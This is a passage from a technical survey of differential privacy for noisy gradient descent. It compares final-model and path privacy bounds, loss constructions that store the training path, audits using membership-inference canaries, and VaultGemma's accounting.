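For nonlinear maps, the distribution of the endpoint has no known closed form, so the proof uses the shifted Rényi divergence, which combines a distance with a divergence. The shifted divergence R_α^(z)(p‖p′) is the smallest value of R_α(q‖p′) over all distributions q obtained from p by moving each point by at most z. Two point masses a distance Δ > 0 apart have infinite Rényi divergence, but their shifted divergence is zero when z ≥ Δ.

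The proof needs a rule for each half of a step:

- **Gaussian noise.** For any a ≥ 0, the shifted divergence at z after adding the noise is at most the one at z + a before it, plus αa²/(2v²).
- **A Lipschitz update.** If the map multiplies distances by at most r, the shifted divergence at rz after the map is at most the one at z before it. If the two runs use different maps that disagree by at most s at any point, rz becomes rz + s.

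To see why the noise rule holds, take z = 0 and let q be the distribution within distance a of p that minimizes R_α(q‖p′). Adding to each draw from p the vector that turns it into a draw from q, and subtracting the same vector from the noise, leaves their sum unchanged. The shifted draw contributes R_α(q‖p′) to the divergence of the pair, and the shifted noise contributes at most αa²/(2v²). Adding the two together cannot increase the divergence, so the same bound holds for the sum.

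The theorem follows by working backwards from the end, where z = 0. Applying the noise rule with a = Δ/k at each of the k steps adds a total of k · α(Δ/k)²/(2v²), which is the stated bound. These steps raise z to Δ, so the remaining divergence, between the starting points, is zero.

This explains why the leakage from a record used only once, j steps before the end, falls as 1/j. The order of the records does not have to be random or secret, which helps when several hospitals take turns updating a model over a channel that others can watch. The last record gets no benefit, so Feldman and colleagues suggest finishing on public records. If there are roughly as many public records as parameters, up to logarithmic factors, the extra error from privacy becomes comparable to ordinary sampling error. *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) tracks the factor r through the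 proof and shows that on the order of log d extra steps are enough for strongly convex losses, where d is the number of parameters.

For a record used in every step, the argument only reproduces the path bound. The two maps differ by s at each step, so the shifts over k steps must add up to ks. The bound is smallest when every shift is s, which gives αks²/(2v²).

### Convex losses on a bounded set

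Altschuler and Talwar avoid this by counting only the last k steps. Suppose training projects θ onto a convex set of diameter W after every step. (The papers write D for the diameter, but here D denotes a dataset.) The two runs are then at most W apart when k steps remain, whatever happened earlier, so the earlier steps don't need to be counted.

For full batches the calculation is short. Split the noise in each of the last k steps into two independent parts, each with variance v²/2. Now imagine that the attacker also sees the first part of each step's noise, with the difference between the two gradient steps added to it under one of the datasets. The two candidate distributions for this quantity are Gaussians at most s apart, so each step contributes at most αs²/v². Once these values are known, both runs apply the same map and add the same kind of remaining noise. The bound for two starting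 points, with Δ = W and variance v²/2, then contributes αW²/(kv²). The total is

(α/v²)(ks² + W²/k).

It is smallest at k = W/s, where it equals 2αWs/v², however long training runs. In the Langevin convention s = ηS/n and v² = 2ησ², so

R_α(final models) ≤ αSW/(nσ²).

In the running example with W = 1, the KL bound levels off at 2 nats. The path bound is tighter until it reaches that level after 250,000 steps. With strong convexity and λ = 1, the limit was about 0.0008 nats. At a fixed noise level, doubling the number of patients halves the 2-nat limit but divides the strongly convex limit by four.

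Altschuler and Talwar's theorem also covers random mini-batches, for which the first part of the noise is combined with the usual amplification by subsampling. If no gradient is longer than G, then after K steps, up to a constant factor,

R_α ≲ (αG²/(n²σ²)) · min{K, Wn/(Gη)},

where σ follows their convention, so that each step adds variance η²σ². (In the paper's symbols, the minimum is min{T, Dn/(Lη)}.) One record moves the parameters by about ηG/n per step on average, so Wn/(Gη) is roughly the number of steps it would need to push a run from one side of the set to the other. With W = G = 1, n = 10,000 and η = 0.1, leakage stops growing after about 100,000 steps. At a batch size of 100, that is 1,000 passes over the data.

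Convexity is needed to apply the Lipschitz rule. A gradient step on a convex, β-smooth loss with η ≤ 2/β never increases the distance between two points, and neither does projection onto a convex set. The distance W comes from the set being bounded. Earlier proofs used only the fact that projection does not increase distances, so their bounds did not improve when the set was smaller. Convexity alone is not enough, since the leakage for a linear loss on an unbounded space grows forever.

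### How much the lower bound covers

Altschuler and Talwar construct a bad case in one dimension to show that the theorem has the right form. Every record has zero loss, except that one record has a linear loss under D′. The parameter then follows a random walk on an interval. The walk is symmetric under D and biased upward under D′. The attacker checks whether the final value is positive.

Projections at the ends of the interval make the exact distributions intractable, so the proof compares the biased walk with a second walk that starts 0.75Wn/(Gη) steps before the biased walk ends, at the bottom of the interval. The second walk tends to lie below the biased walk, but its drift still carries it about three quarters of the way up the interval. The biased walk therefore ends in the upper half far more often than the symmetric one.

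The result matches the upper bound up to a constant, but it requires W to be large compared with the noise accumulated over Wn/(Gη) steps, a condition that Altschuler and Talwar call mild. With the constants in their proof, GW/(ηnσ²) must be at least 750. The upper bound flattens out at α times this quantity, so the lower bound confirms the plateau only where the privacy guarantee is far too weak to be useful.

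With stronger noise, the KL divergence after long training can be much lower than the coupling bound. As the step size shrinks, the model's distribution after long training approaches the Gibbs distribution on the bounded set. Replacing a record changes the log-density by an amount that varies by at most q = SW/(nσ²) across that set, so Hoeffding's lemma limits the KL divergence to q²/8, compared with q from the coupling bound. At q = 0.1, the Hoeffding bound is 0.00125 nats and the coupling bound is 0.1 nats. The coupling bound, however, holds throughout training, including before convergence.

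### What non-convexity costs

Chien and Li keep the two-part division of the noise and improve the rest of the analysis. They first track the distance between the coupled runs instead of assuming that it is W. If an update multiplies distances by at most r, a distance z becomes at most min(rz + s, W) after one step. For a strongly convex loss, r = 1 − ηλ and the distance never exceeds S/(nλ), so the analysis doesn't need the bounded set.

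They also choose the shifts optimally. A shift of a in the j-th counted step covers only a/r^j of the original distance, because that distance may have been multiplied by r^j in the meantime. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the cheapest shifts that cover W cost

αW² / (2v²(r⁻² + r⁻⁴ + … + r⁻²ᵏ))

if all the noise is available for this purpose. With r = 1, the sum is k and extra steps keep lowering the cost.

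Nothing in this calculation requires r ≤ 1. On a non-convex β-smooth loss, a gradient step can push two points apart by a factor of 1 + ηβ, for example on either side of a ridge. The sum then never exceeds 1/(r² − 1), however many steps one counts. At ηβ = 0.02, an unlimited number of steps hides the starting point no better than 25 steps would on a convex loss. For small steps, the diameter term cannot fall below about

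αβW²/(2σ²).

This expression does not contain n, so adding patients cannot reduce it. A larger dataset only delays when the distance between the runs could reach W. In the running example with β = W = 1, the distance could reach W after about 360 steps, and doubling n adds about 35 steps.

For comparison, we can count only the noise in the last step, as if the hospital had added it once to an output that could lie anywhere in the set. This gives a bound of αW²/(2v²). The table shows the limits for very long training in the running example.

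| Analysis | Limit of the KL bound (nats) |
|---|---|
| Strongly convex, λ = 1 | 0.0008 |
| Convex, W = 1 | 2 |
| Non-convex, β = 1, W = 1 | about 1,300 |
| Noise in the last step only, W = 1 | 31,250 |
| Path bound | none |

The non-convex bound converges and is about 25 times better than the bound from the last step alone. But the path bound would reach the same level only after roughly 160 million steps. To lower the limit to half a nat, the hospital would have to confine the parameters to a set of diameter 0.02 or use 50 times as much noise. Nobody has proved a matching lower bound for this case, so the real leakage may be smaller. For some non-convex losses, however, hiding the path provably does not help.

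Chien and Li also relax smoothness, requiring only a Hölder-continuous gradient, meaning that the gradients at two points a distance x apart differ by at most Hxᵖ for some p between 0 and 1. This is ordinary smoothness when p = 1, but for smaller p the gradient can change very sharply over short distances. With p = ½ and ηH = 0.02, one step can increase the distance between two points from 10⁻⁶ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of 21. The Lipschitz rule no longer applies, but a version that replaces rx with x + ηHxᵖ does, and the resulting bound still levels off.

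Even this condition excludes networks whose gradients are discontinuous, as they can be with ReLU units. Chien and Li estimated H for a small two-layer network at several values of p, but they do not claim that neural networks satisfy the condition in general. A privacy guarantee needs a value of H that holds everywhere in the set, which an estimate from sampled points cannot establish.

### A third run between the two

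The shifted divergence is an awkward tool because it only says that a suitable intermediate distribution exists. Bok, Su and Altschuler (2024), in *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy*, construct one explicitly. Let φ and φ′ be the gradient steps on D and D′, and θ and θ′ the corresponding runs. An auxiliary run θ̃ starts level with θ′ at some chosen step and then follows

θ̃ ← tφ(θ) + (1 − t)φ′(θ̃) + noise,

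using the same noise as θ. The weight t can change from step to step and equals 1 in the last one, so θ̃ ends exactly where θ does. Comparing θ with θ′ at the end therefore amounts to comparing θ̃ with θ′, which only requires paying for the steps since they were level.

If θ and θ̃ are at most z apart before a step, the auxiliary run deviates from the D′ update by at most a = t(rz + s), and the remaining distance is at most rz + s − a. Each deviation is a shift between two Gaussians. Combining these shifts over all steps shows that the final models are at least as hard to tell apart as two unit-variance Gaussians whose means differ by m, where m² is the sum of a²/v² over the steps.

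For a strongly convex loss, the auxiliary run can start at the beginning, where z = 0. The shifts then have to satisfy Σ r^(K−k)aₖ = s(1 − r^K)/(1 − r) over K steps, and by Cauchy-Schwarz the smallest possible value is

m² = (s²/v²) · ((1 − r^K)/(1 + r^K)) · ((1 + r)/(1 − r)).

Mean estimation from a fixed start, the example from the strongly convex section, attains this value exactly. So no better bound is possible for that class of losses at step sizes up to 2/(β + λ). This bound on the Rényi divergence is roughly half that of Chourasia and colleagues.

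The gain in ε is larger because a comparison with Gaussians describes the attacker's whole trade-off between false positives and false negatives and avoids the loss from a Rényi conversion. In the running example with λ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε falls from 0.27 to about 0.12. For convex losses on a bounded set, the same construction gives m² = 4Ws/v² when W/s is a whole number. In the running example, this corresponds to the KL bound of 2 nats, but it limits the insurer's membership advantage to 0.68, while the KL bound alone allowed 0.93.

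It leaves the convex bound weak under strong noise. For the Gibbs distribution on a bounded set, Bok and colleagues report improving on the classical guarantee with δ = 0 when q, the variation in the log-density, exceeds about 1.35.

They also compared privacy accounting methods for logistic regression on MNIST with a quadratic penalty. Every comparison used the same training algorithm, with mini-batches in a fixed cyclic order. The table gives ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

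| Passes over the data | Path bound | Earlier final-model bounds | Shifted interpolation | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.51 | 5.82 | 4.34 | 90.12% |
| 100 | 49.88 | 7.61 | 5.60 | 90.94% |
| 200 | 83.83 | 9.88 | 7.58 | 91.37% |

Hiding the path lowers ε substantially, and the better proof lowers it by about another quarter. However, ε is still rising after 200 passes, so these runs stop well before it levels off. The last 150 passes add 1.25 points of accuracy and raise ε by more than 3.

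### Noise along a few directions

An explicit auxiliary run also helps with zeroth-order training, where the shifted divergence fails. Zeroth-order training estimates slopes by evaluating the loss at two nearby points along a random direction, which avoids the memory needed to compute a gradient for every record. Other groups have used it to fine-tune models with more than 60 billion parameters under differential privacy. A record can affect an update only along the chosen directions, so adding noise only there is efficient. But this noise cannot mask differences between the two runs in other directions, so the noise rule no longer applies. The standard proof also needs a Lipschitz factor that always holds, while the random update has a good one only with high probability.

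*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2026) adds part of the noise along the chosen directions and the rest across the whole space. The first part hides the record's effect on the current step, and the second hides the distance between the runs left over from earlier steps. The proof connects the two real runs through an auxiliary run, and the small probability that an update expands distances too much counts toward δ.

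For strongly convex losses, the bound on ε levels off. The plateau falls as 1/√m when each step uses m perpendicular directions and the total noise stays fixed. The path bound for purely directional noise does not improve in this way.

The closed-form result has demanding conditions, however. With a million parameters, 10,000 records, δ = 10⁻⁵ and a largest curvature ten times the smallest, it requires about 17,800 directions per step if the largest curvature times the radius of the set equals the gradient limit. Each direction needs two loss evaluations for every record. Many private zeroth-order methods use a single direction per step. The general theorem allows other choices and non-convex losses, but one has to compute its bound numerically.

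### Adding the noise once

Instead of adding noise at every step, the hospital can use output perturbation, which trains without noise and adds a Gaussian vector to the result. The guarantee follows directly from tracking the distance between two runs. On a λ-strongly convex loss, two noiseless runs from the same start stay within S/(nλ) of each other after any number of steps, so adding noise of variance V to the results limits the KL divergence to S²/(2λ²n²V).

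Objective perturbation instead draws one Gaussian vector u before training, adds the linear term u · θ to the loss, and publishes the minimiser. At the minimum, ∇L(θ) + u = 0, so for a fixed dataset each published θ corresponds to exactly one u. A change of variables then gives the density of θ.

The three methods differ in accuracy on a quadratic loss, even when the noise is set to give them the same worst-case KL divergence. Suppose that replacing a record shifts the gradient by a constant vector, which can point in any direction and has length at most S/n. In a direction with curvature a, converged Langevin training raises the expected loss by σ²/2. Output perturbation raises it by a/λ times that amount, because it adds as much noise in steep directions as in flat ones. Objective perturbation raises it by λ/a times that amount, because the shift caused by u is divided by a, which divides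 its variance by a². This favours objective perturbation, but replacing a real record usually changes the curvature too, which adds a term to the privacy loss.

The classical proof for objective perturbation requires the exact minimiser, but a computer always stops before reaching it. Earlier work dealt with this by adding a second, smaller amount of noise to the output. In *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, Watkins and Arora (2026) analyse the unfinished run, θ ← θ − η(∇L(θ) + u), with the same noise u in every step. They prove that after enough steps the final θ is still an invertible function of u, except for rare large draws whose probability is included in δ. The change of variables from the classical proof then still works, with a correction that shrinks geometrically as training continues.

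The proof covers generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, with a strongly convex penalty and a loss whose second derivative changes smoothly. In these models one record affects the gradient only along its own features, so the privacy bound does not depend on the number of parameters. For logistic regression with a million records, 10,000 parameters and λ = 0.01, noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ per coordinate gives ε = 1 with δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁸. The main theorem requires at least 1,319 steps, while a sharper calculation with δ = 10⁻⁷ requires 519.

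These minimum step counts come from the proof and do not necessarily mean that more leaks earlier in training. A single step from a fixed start releases one gradient with Gaussian noise added. In mean estimation, the leakage is the same after any number of steps, because θ is always x̄ − u times a known factor.

If the hospital draws noise only once, it also has to keep the path secret. Someone who sees three consecutive parameter vectors can subtract one update from the next, which cancels the noise vector u and leaves the exact change in the gradient between two known points. For logistic regression, that change generally differs between D and D′. An attacker who knows the other records can then identify the dataset with certainty, and the KL divergence between the paths is infinite.

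## Non-convex losses and the limits of hiding the path

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so most of the final-model bounds do not apply to them. Chien and Li's bound covers smooth non-convex losses, but in the running example it levels off at about 1,300 nats. Either better proofs could lower that figure, or some networks leak that much through their final parameters.

With a linear loss on an unbounded parameter space, the final model reveals as much as the whole path when training uses full batches, but less when it uses mini-batches. An attacker who sees the path can check each update separately for signs of the patient's record. With a linear loss, the final model contains only the sum of the updates, which mixes the few that used the record with the noise from all the others. In the running example with secret batches of 20, the path bound was 0.017 nats after 1,000 steps, while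 the final model under a linear loss leaks about 0.008. A non-convex loss might preserve information that is lost in this sum.

### Contraction on a bounded set

Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, prove a bound that levels off without assuming that the loss is convex or smooth. They work with the hockey-stick divergence,

E_ε(p‖p′) = the largest value of p(A) − e^ε p′(A) over all sets A of outputs.

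This is the smallest δ for which the (ε, δ) condition holds for p against p′.

Suppose two distributions are supported on a set of diameter R, and training adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation v to both. The noise multiplies their hockey-stick divergence by at most θ, which is the same divergence between two Gaussians whose means are R/v standard deviations apart. Two Gaussians always overlap, so θ is below 1.

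Now let training project the parameters onto a set of diameter W after every step, and clip gradients at length C. A step moves each run by at most ηC before the noise, so R is at most W + 2ηC. If the batch does not contain the patient's record, which happens with probability 1 − q for q = b/n, both runs apply the same map and the divergence shrinks by the factor θ. If the batch does contain it, the proof assumes the worst, a divergence of 1 before the noise and θ after it. Together,

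δ(after the step) ≤ (1 − q)θ · δ(before the step) + qθ.

However long training lasts, δ therefore stays below qθ/(1 − (1 − q)θ), and the bound approaches this limit exponentially fast.

In one figure, Asoodeh and Diaz use W = 3, v = 1, C = 2, η = 0.01 and q = 0.001. At ε = 3, θ is about 0.58 and δ levels off at about 0.0014. For δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit on ε is about 11.

In that example, the whole parameter set is only three times as wide as the noise in a single step. In the running example with W = 1 and C = 2, R is 270 times the noise, and θ differs from 1 by less than 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰. Shrinking the set doesn't solve the problem, because 2ηC alone is 20 times the noise, and at that distance the bound on ε is still above 200. The proof doesn't use the fact that one record has only a small effect on a batch. With full batches, q = 1 and the bound is θ, the same as the bound from counting only the last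 step's noise.

High dimension makes this worse. In a model with a million parameters, one step's noise vector is about 1,000v long. Projecting onto a ball of diameter 3v would shrink almost every update more than six hundredfold, along with whatever the model had learned in that step.

Asoodeh and Diaz also replace the projection with weight decay, which multiplies the parameters by 1 − λ at every step. The proof compares this run with a projected one whose ball is so large that the projection almost never acts. Its radius must be at least about v√d/λ for d parameters, or 100,000v for a million parameters and λ = 0.01. The printed theorem uses a radius where the contraction factor calls for a diameter, so the correct bound is even weaker. Asoodeh and Diaz say it is unclear whether this version levels off at all. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in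 the Hidden State Threat Model*, call both the projection and the strong decay unrealistic for large networks.

### A loss that stores the whole path

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructs a non-convex loss for which the final model leaks as much as the whole path. The model has one parameter, and the step size and clipping threshold are both 1. Every record is 0, except that D has one extra record equal to 1. In each step, an attacker who sees the path observes a value u, which is Gaussian noise with standard deviation s, plus 1 if the batch contained the extra record. The evidence from that step is

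L(u) = log( 1 − q + q e^((2u − 1)/(2s²)) ),

and the best attack adds up L(u) over all steps and compares the total with a threshold.

Annamalai chooses the gradients so that training itself computes this total. The parameter holds two numbers at once, with the running total in its higher digits and the latest noisy value u in its lower ones. Each step then does the following:

1. It rounds θ to the nearest ten to recover the running total. The remainder is u.
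2. It computes L(u) to two decimal places and multiplies it by 1,000, so that the result affects only the tens and higher digits.
3. It adds this number to θ and subtracts u, which clears the lower digits for the next noisy value.

The change in step 3 is far larger than one clipped gradient can produce, so the loss divides it equally among the records in the batch. This is why the experiments use a dataset of 10 billion zeros. The attacker decodes the final θ in the same way and gets the total, apart from rounding.

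Annamalai ran this training 5,000 times on each dataset, for theoretical ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, with either 100 or 1,024 steps. The ε estimated from the final parameter matched the ε from path accounting. The estimates have no confidence intervals, but the construction explains why they match.

*The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) gives another example, using a penalty term whose gradient is not clipped. At every step, the penalty moves each coordinate's value into the next coordinate and multiplies it by a large constant, so later noise hardly affects it. The final parameters then contain a noisy copy of every step.

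### Why the theorems do not conflict

Chien and Li's theorem does not cover Annamalai's loss because of the rounding. Parameter values just below and just above a rounding boundary have remainders of about 5 and −5, so they receive very different updates however close together they are. Neither smoothness nor the weaker Hölder condition allows such a jump. Replacing the jump with a steep ramp would satisfy the smoothness condition, but with a very large constant, which would make the bound weak.

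Asoodeh and Diaz's theorem allows jumps, but it requires a bounded set, and Annamalai's training has no projection to keep it in one. If we added a projection, its interval would have to be 10,000 wide to store totals between −5 and 5. With noise of standard deviation 1, the theorem would then limit ε only to about 50 million, which is too weak to rule out any leakage the construction produces. A useful bound would require the noise in one step to blur a large part of the interval, which would also destroy the stored digits.

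So no theorem can show that hiding the path improves privacy for every clipped loss. Annamalai leaves open whether ordinary losses, such as cross-entropy on a ReLU network, have a property that rules out this kind of storage.

### How an audit works

Without a proof for ordinary networks, researchers measure leakage by attacking models they have trained themselves. An auditor chooses a dataset and a canary, which is the record or gradient to be detected, and trains many models, about half of them with the canary. The attack gives each model a score, such as how low its loss on the canary is, and guesses that training included the canary if the score exceeds a threshold. The auditor counts the errors and computes upper confidence limits for the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). Differential privacy requires 1 − FNR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, so

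ε ≥ log( (1 − FNR − δ)/FPR ).

Accounting gives an upper bound on ε, and an audit gives a lower bound. If the two are equal, the accounting is tight. A gap means that the accounting is loose, the attack used in the audit is weak, or both.

Certifying a high ε this way requires training many models. Even with 2,500 models on each side and no errors, the 97.5% upper confidence limits on the error rates are about 0.0015, so the formula gives at most 6.5. Many auditors therefore assume that the error rates trade off as they would for two Gaussians. They estimate the distance between the means from a single threshold and convert it to ε. This can certify much larger values from the same runs, but only if the Gaussian assumption is accurate.

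### Large and small batches

Cebere and colleagues audited 5,000 models per experiment with an attacker who sees only the initial and final parameters. They inserted a gradient of the maximum length C, always along the same coordinate, rather than a record. The score is how far that coordinate moved during training. They trained a convolutional network and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and a network with 68 parameters on housing data.

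When they inserted the canary's gradient at each of 250 steps, the lower bound for the two image networks matched the path accounting. They attribute this to the other records' gradients being spread over so many coordinates that they barely affect the chosen one, which lets the canary's contributions add up as with a linear loss. In the 68-parameter network, the other gradients interfered. Choosing the coordinate at random left a gap between the lower bound and the path accounting, but choosing the one that moved least in a prior simulation of the training nearly closed it.

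They also inserted the gradient every 5 or 25 steps, in longer runs with the same 250 insertions. Path accounting gives the same ε for all three schedules because it does not count the noise added between insertions. The audit found a lower ε, and the gap grew as the insertions became rarer.

To test whether a stronger attack could close the gap, they let the attacker design the loss as well. The canary now appears only in the first step. After that, the other B records in the batch push the parameter at full strength away from a threshold, further to whichever side it is already on. If B is large relative to the noise, the parameter moves so far that noise rarely brings it back across the threshold, so the side it was on after the first step stays visible for the rest of training.

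Cebere and colleagues simulated 25 steps of this process with batches of 1 to 16 records and noise multipliers of 1 and 8. For batches large enough relative to the noise, the lower bound stayed at its first-step value, so hiding the later steps gave no extra protection. For small batches, the bound fell at first and then levelled off above zero. This makes sense because the pushes grow in proportion to the number of steps, while the accumulated noise grows only with the square root of that number. But for a record used once under a convex loss, the leakage tends to zero.

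The match for large batches needs some caution because the published equations divide the noise in later steps by B but not the noise in the first step. That difference alone would help large batches preserve the first step's signal. If the noise were equal in every step, the pushes would still preserve the side of the threshold, and with it the attacker's full membership advantage. Preserving the rest of the information would take something more like Annamalai's encoding, which also depends on large batches.

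A better theorem may therefore be possible for small batches, but the improvement would be limited. No theorem can show that a record's leakage fades to zero for every non-convex loss, however many steps follow the record's last use.

### How reliable the audits are

To save computation, Cebere and colleagues chose the attack's threshold using the same scores they used to compute the bound. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this common practice inflates the bound. If an auditor tries many thresholds and reports the best one, part of the measured success is luck, which the usual confidence interval does not account for. In simulations where the true leakage was known, lower bounds at a nominal 95% confidence level exceeded the true value up to 19.4% of the time.

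They repeated several earlier audits and recomputed the bounds with valid methods. The table gives their results for two audits of the final model. The first is Cebere and colleagues' housing experiment with a random coordinate and an insertion at every step. In the second, Annamalai and De Cristofaro fine-tune the last layer of a CIFAR-10 model from a worst-case starting point.

| Audit | ε from accounting | Audited ε, threshold chosen on the same scores | Audited ε, corrected |
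|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 1 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Housing | 4 | 3.31 | 3.01 |
| Housing | 8 | 7.11 | 6.60 |
| Housing | 24 | 20.02 | 18.94 |
| CIFAR-10, last layer | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, last layer | 4 | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| CIFAR-10, last layer | 10 | 9.14 | 8.06 |

The correction matters most when ε is small. At larger values, the final model still leaks most of what path accounting allows, at least under these conditions, which favour the attacker.

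Training thousands of models is impractical for a large network, so other audits use many canaries in a single run. Each canary is included with probability one half, and the audit counts how often the attack correctly guesses whether a canary was included. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025) reports tight lower bounds from this approach. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) recovers 63% to 84% of the theoretical ε for DP-SGD, but its attacker can see inside the training process. According to Dorseuil and colleagues, one-run audits are not yet tight for attackers without that access.

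A low audit result is also weak evidence of safety. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) modifies DP-SGD to periodically drop the records that score as most unusual, for example those with the largest gradients. Each record's score depends only on that record and the noisy model, so removing the k highest-scoring records from two neighbouring datasets leaves them neighbouring, and the proved ε stays the same. Yet the audited ε fell to about zero in some tests, with little loss of accuracy.

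Most audits use mislabelled or otherwise unusual records as canaries, and this filter removes such records. Modi and colleagues also tried canaries designed to get past it, and the filter still lowered the audited ε. They conclude that either the true leakage is smaller than the theory predicts or the existing attacks miss it. The hospital can at least rule out some of the strongest attacks by computing all gradients itself and never publishing intermediate models.

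### An estimate from linear losses

Steinke and colleagues propose an estimate for the final model that needs no audit, which is to calculate the leakage as if the loss were linear. If each of K steps uses the record with probability q, the record contributes to a random number of steps, which follows a binomial distribution. In units of the clipping threshold, the attacker has to distinguish

Binomial(K, q) + Gaussian noise of variance Ks² from the same noise alone,

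where s is the noise multiplier. Standard accounting software can compute the resulting ε. The next table compares it with path accounting and with attacks on the final model, for an image network trained on CIFAR-10 and for the language model Gemma 2 fine-tuned on conversations.

| Model | Batch size | ε, path accounting | ε, linear estimate | ε, audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8 | 6.34 | 1.7 |
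| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches make the path guarantee much worse but hardly change the other two columns. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also similar, at 79.5% for the largest batches and 78.2% for the smallest. Steinke and colleagues suggest that large batches, the standard advice for private training, may matter less for actual privacy than for the proof.

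The true ε can exceed the estimate. In one small three-step example, the linear calculation gives an ε of 2.222, but adding a quadratic penalty raises the true value to at least 2.274. Such excesses were at most about 3% in tests, but for losses that store the path, the true ε can exceed the estimate by as much as path accounting allows. No known condition excludes those losses and provably holds for real networks.

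### Accounting in large training runs

Google's VaultGemma is a 1-billion-parameter language model trained privately from the start of pretraining. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe it as the largest open-weight model of this kind at its release. They trained it with DP-SGD for 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences per batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each 1,024-token sequence. They calculated this guarantee with a lossless accountant, so it is a path bound.

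The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences of this length. If training used all of them, δ is slightly above 1/n, although the usual advice is to keep it far below 1/n. The guarantee also treats repeated sequences as separate records, and some documents could appear up to seven times. Information about a person that occurs in several sequences therefore has weaker protection than ε = 2.

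Under the same assumption about the data, each sequence was used about four times on average, and Steinke and colleagues' linear estimate for the final model gives an ε of about 0.1. The gap is large because each batch is a tiny fraction of the data and each step adds little noise. An attacker who sees the path could occasionally spot a sequence in a single update, but the noise would hide it in the sum of 100,000 updates. The developers could have used much less noise if a theorem had justified relying on that estimate.

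Noise greatly reduced VaultGemma's accuracy on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. It answered 11% of questions correctly, compared with 40% for a non-private Gemma model of the same size. But Sinha and colleagues detected no memorisation when they prompted it with the first 50 tokens of each of about a million training excerpts, while every non-private Gemma model they tested showed some.

A final-model bound would have been hard to use for such a run. The convergent bounds require convexity, a limit on how sharply the gradient can change, or a parameter set that is small relative to the noise. A developer can restrict the parameter set by projection, but a set small enough to help would prevent a large model from learning. The theorems also mostly apply to the plain noisy gradient step, while path accounting also covers momentum, adaptive step sizes and published checkpoints.
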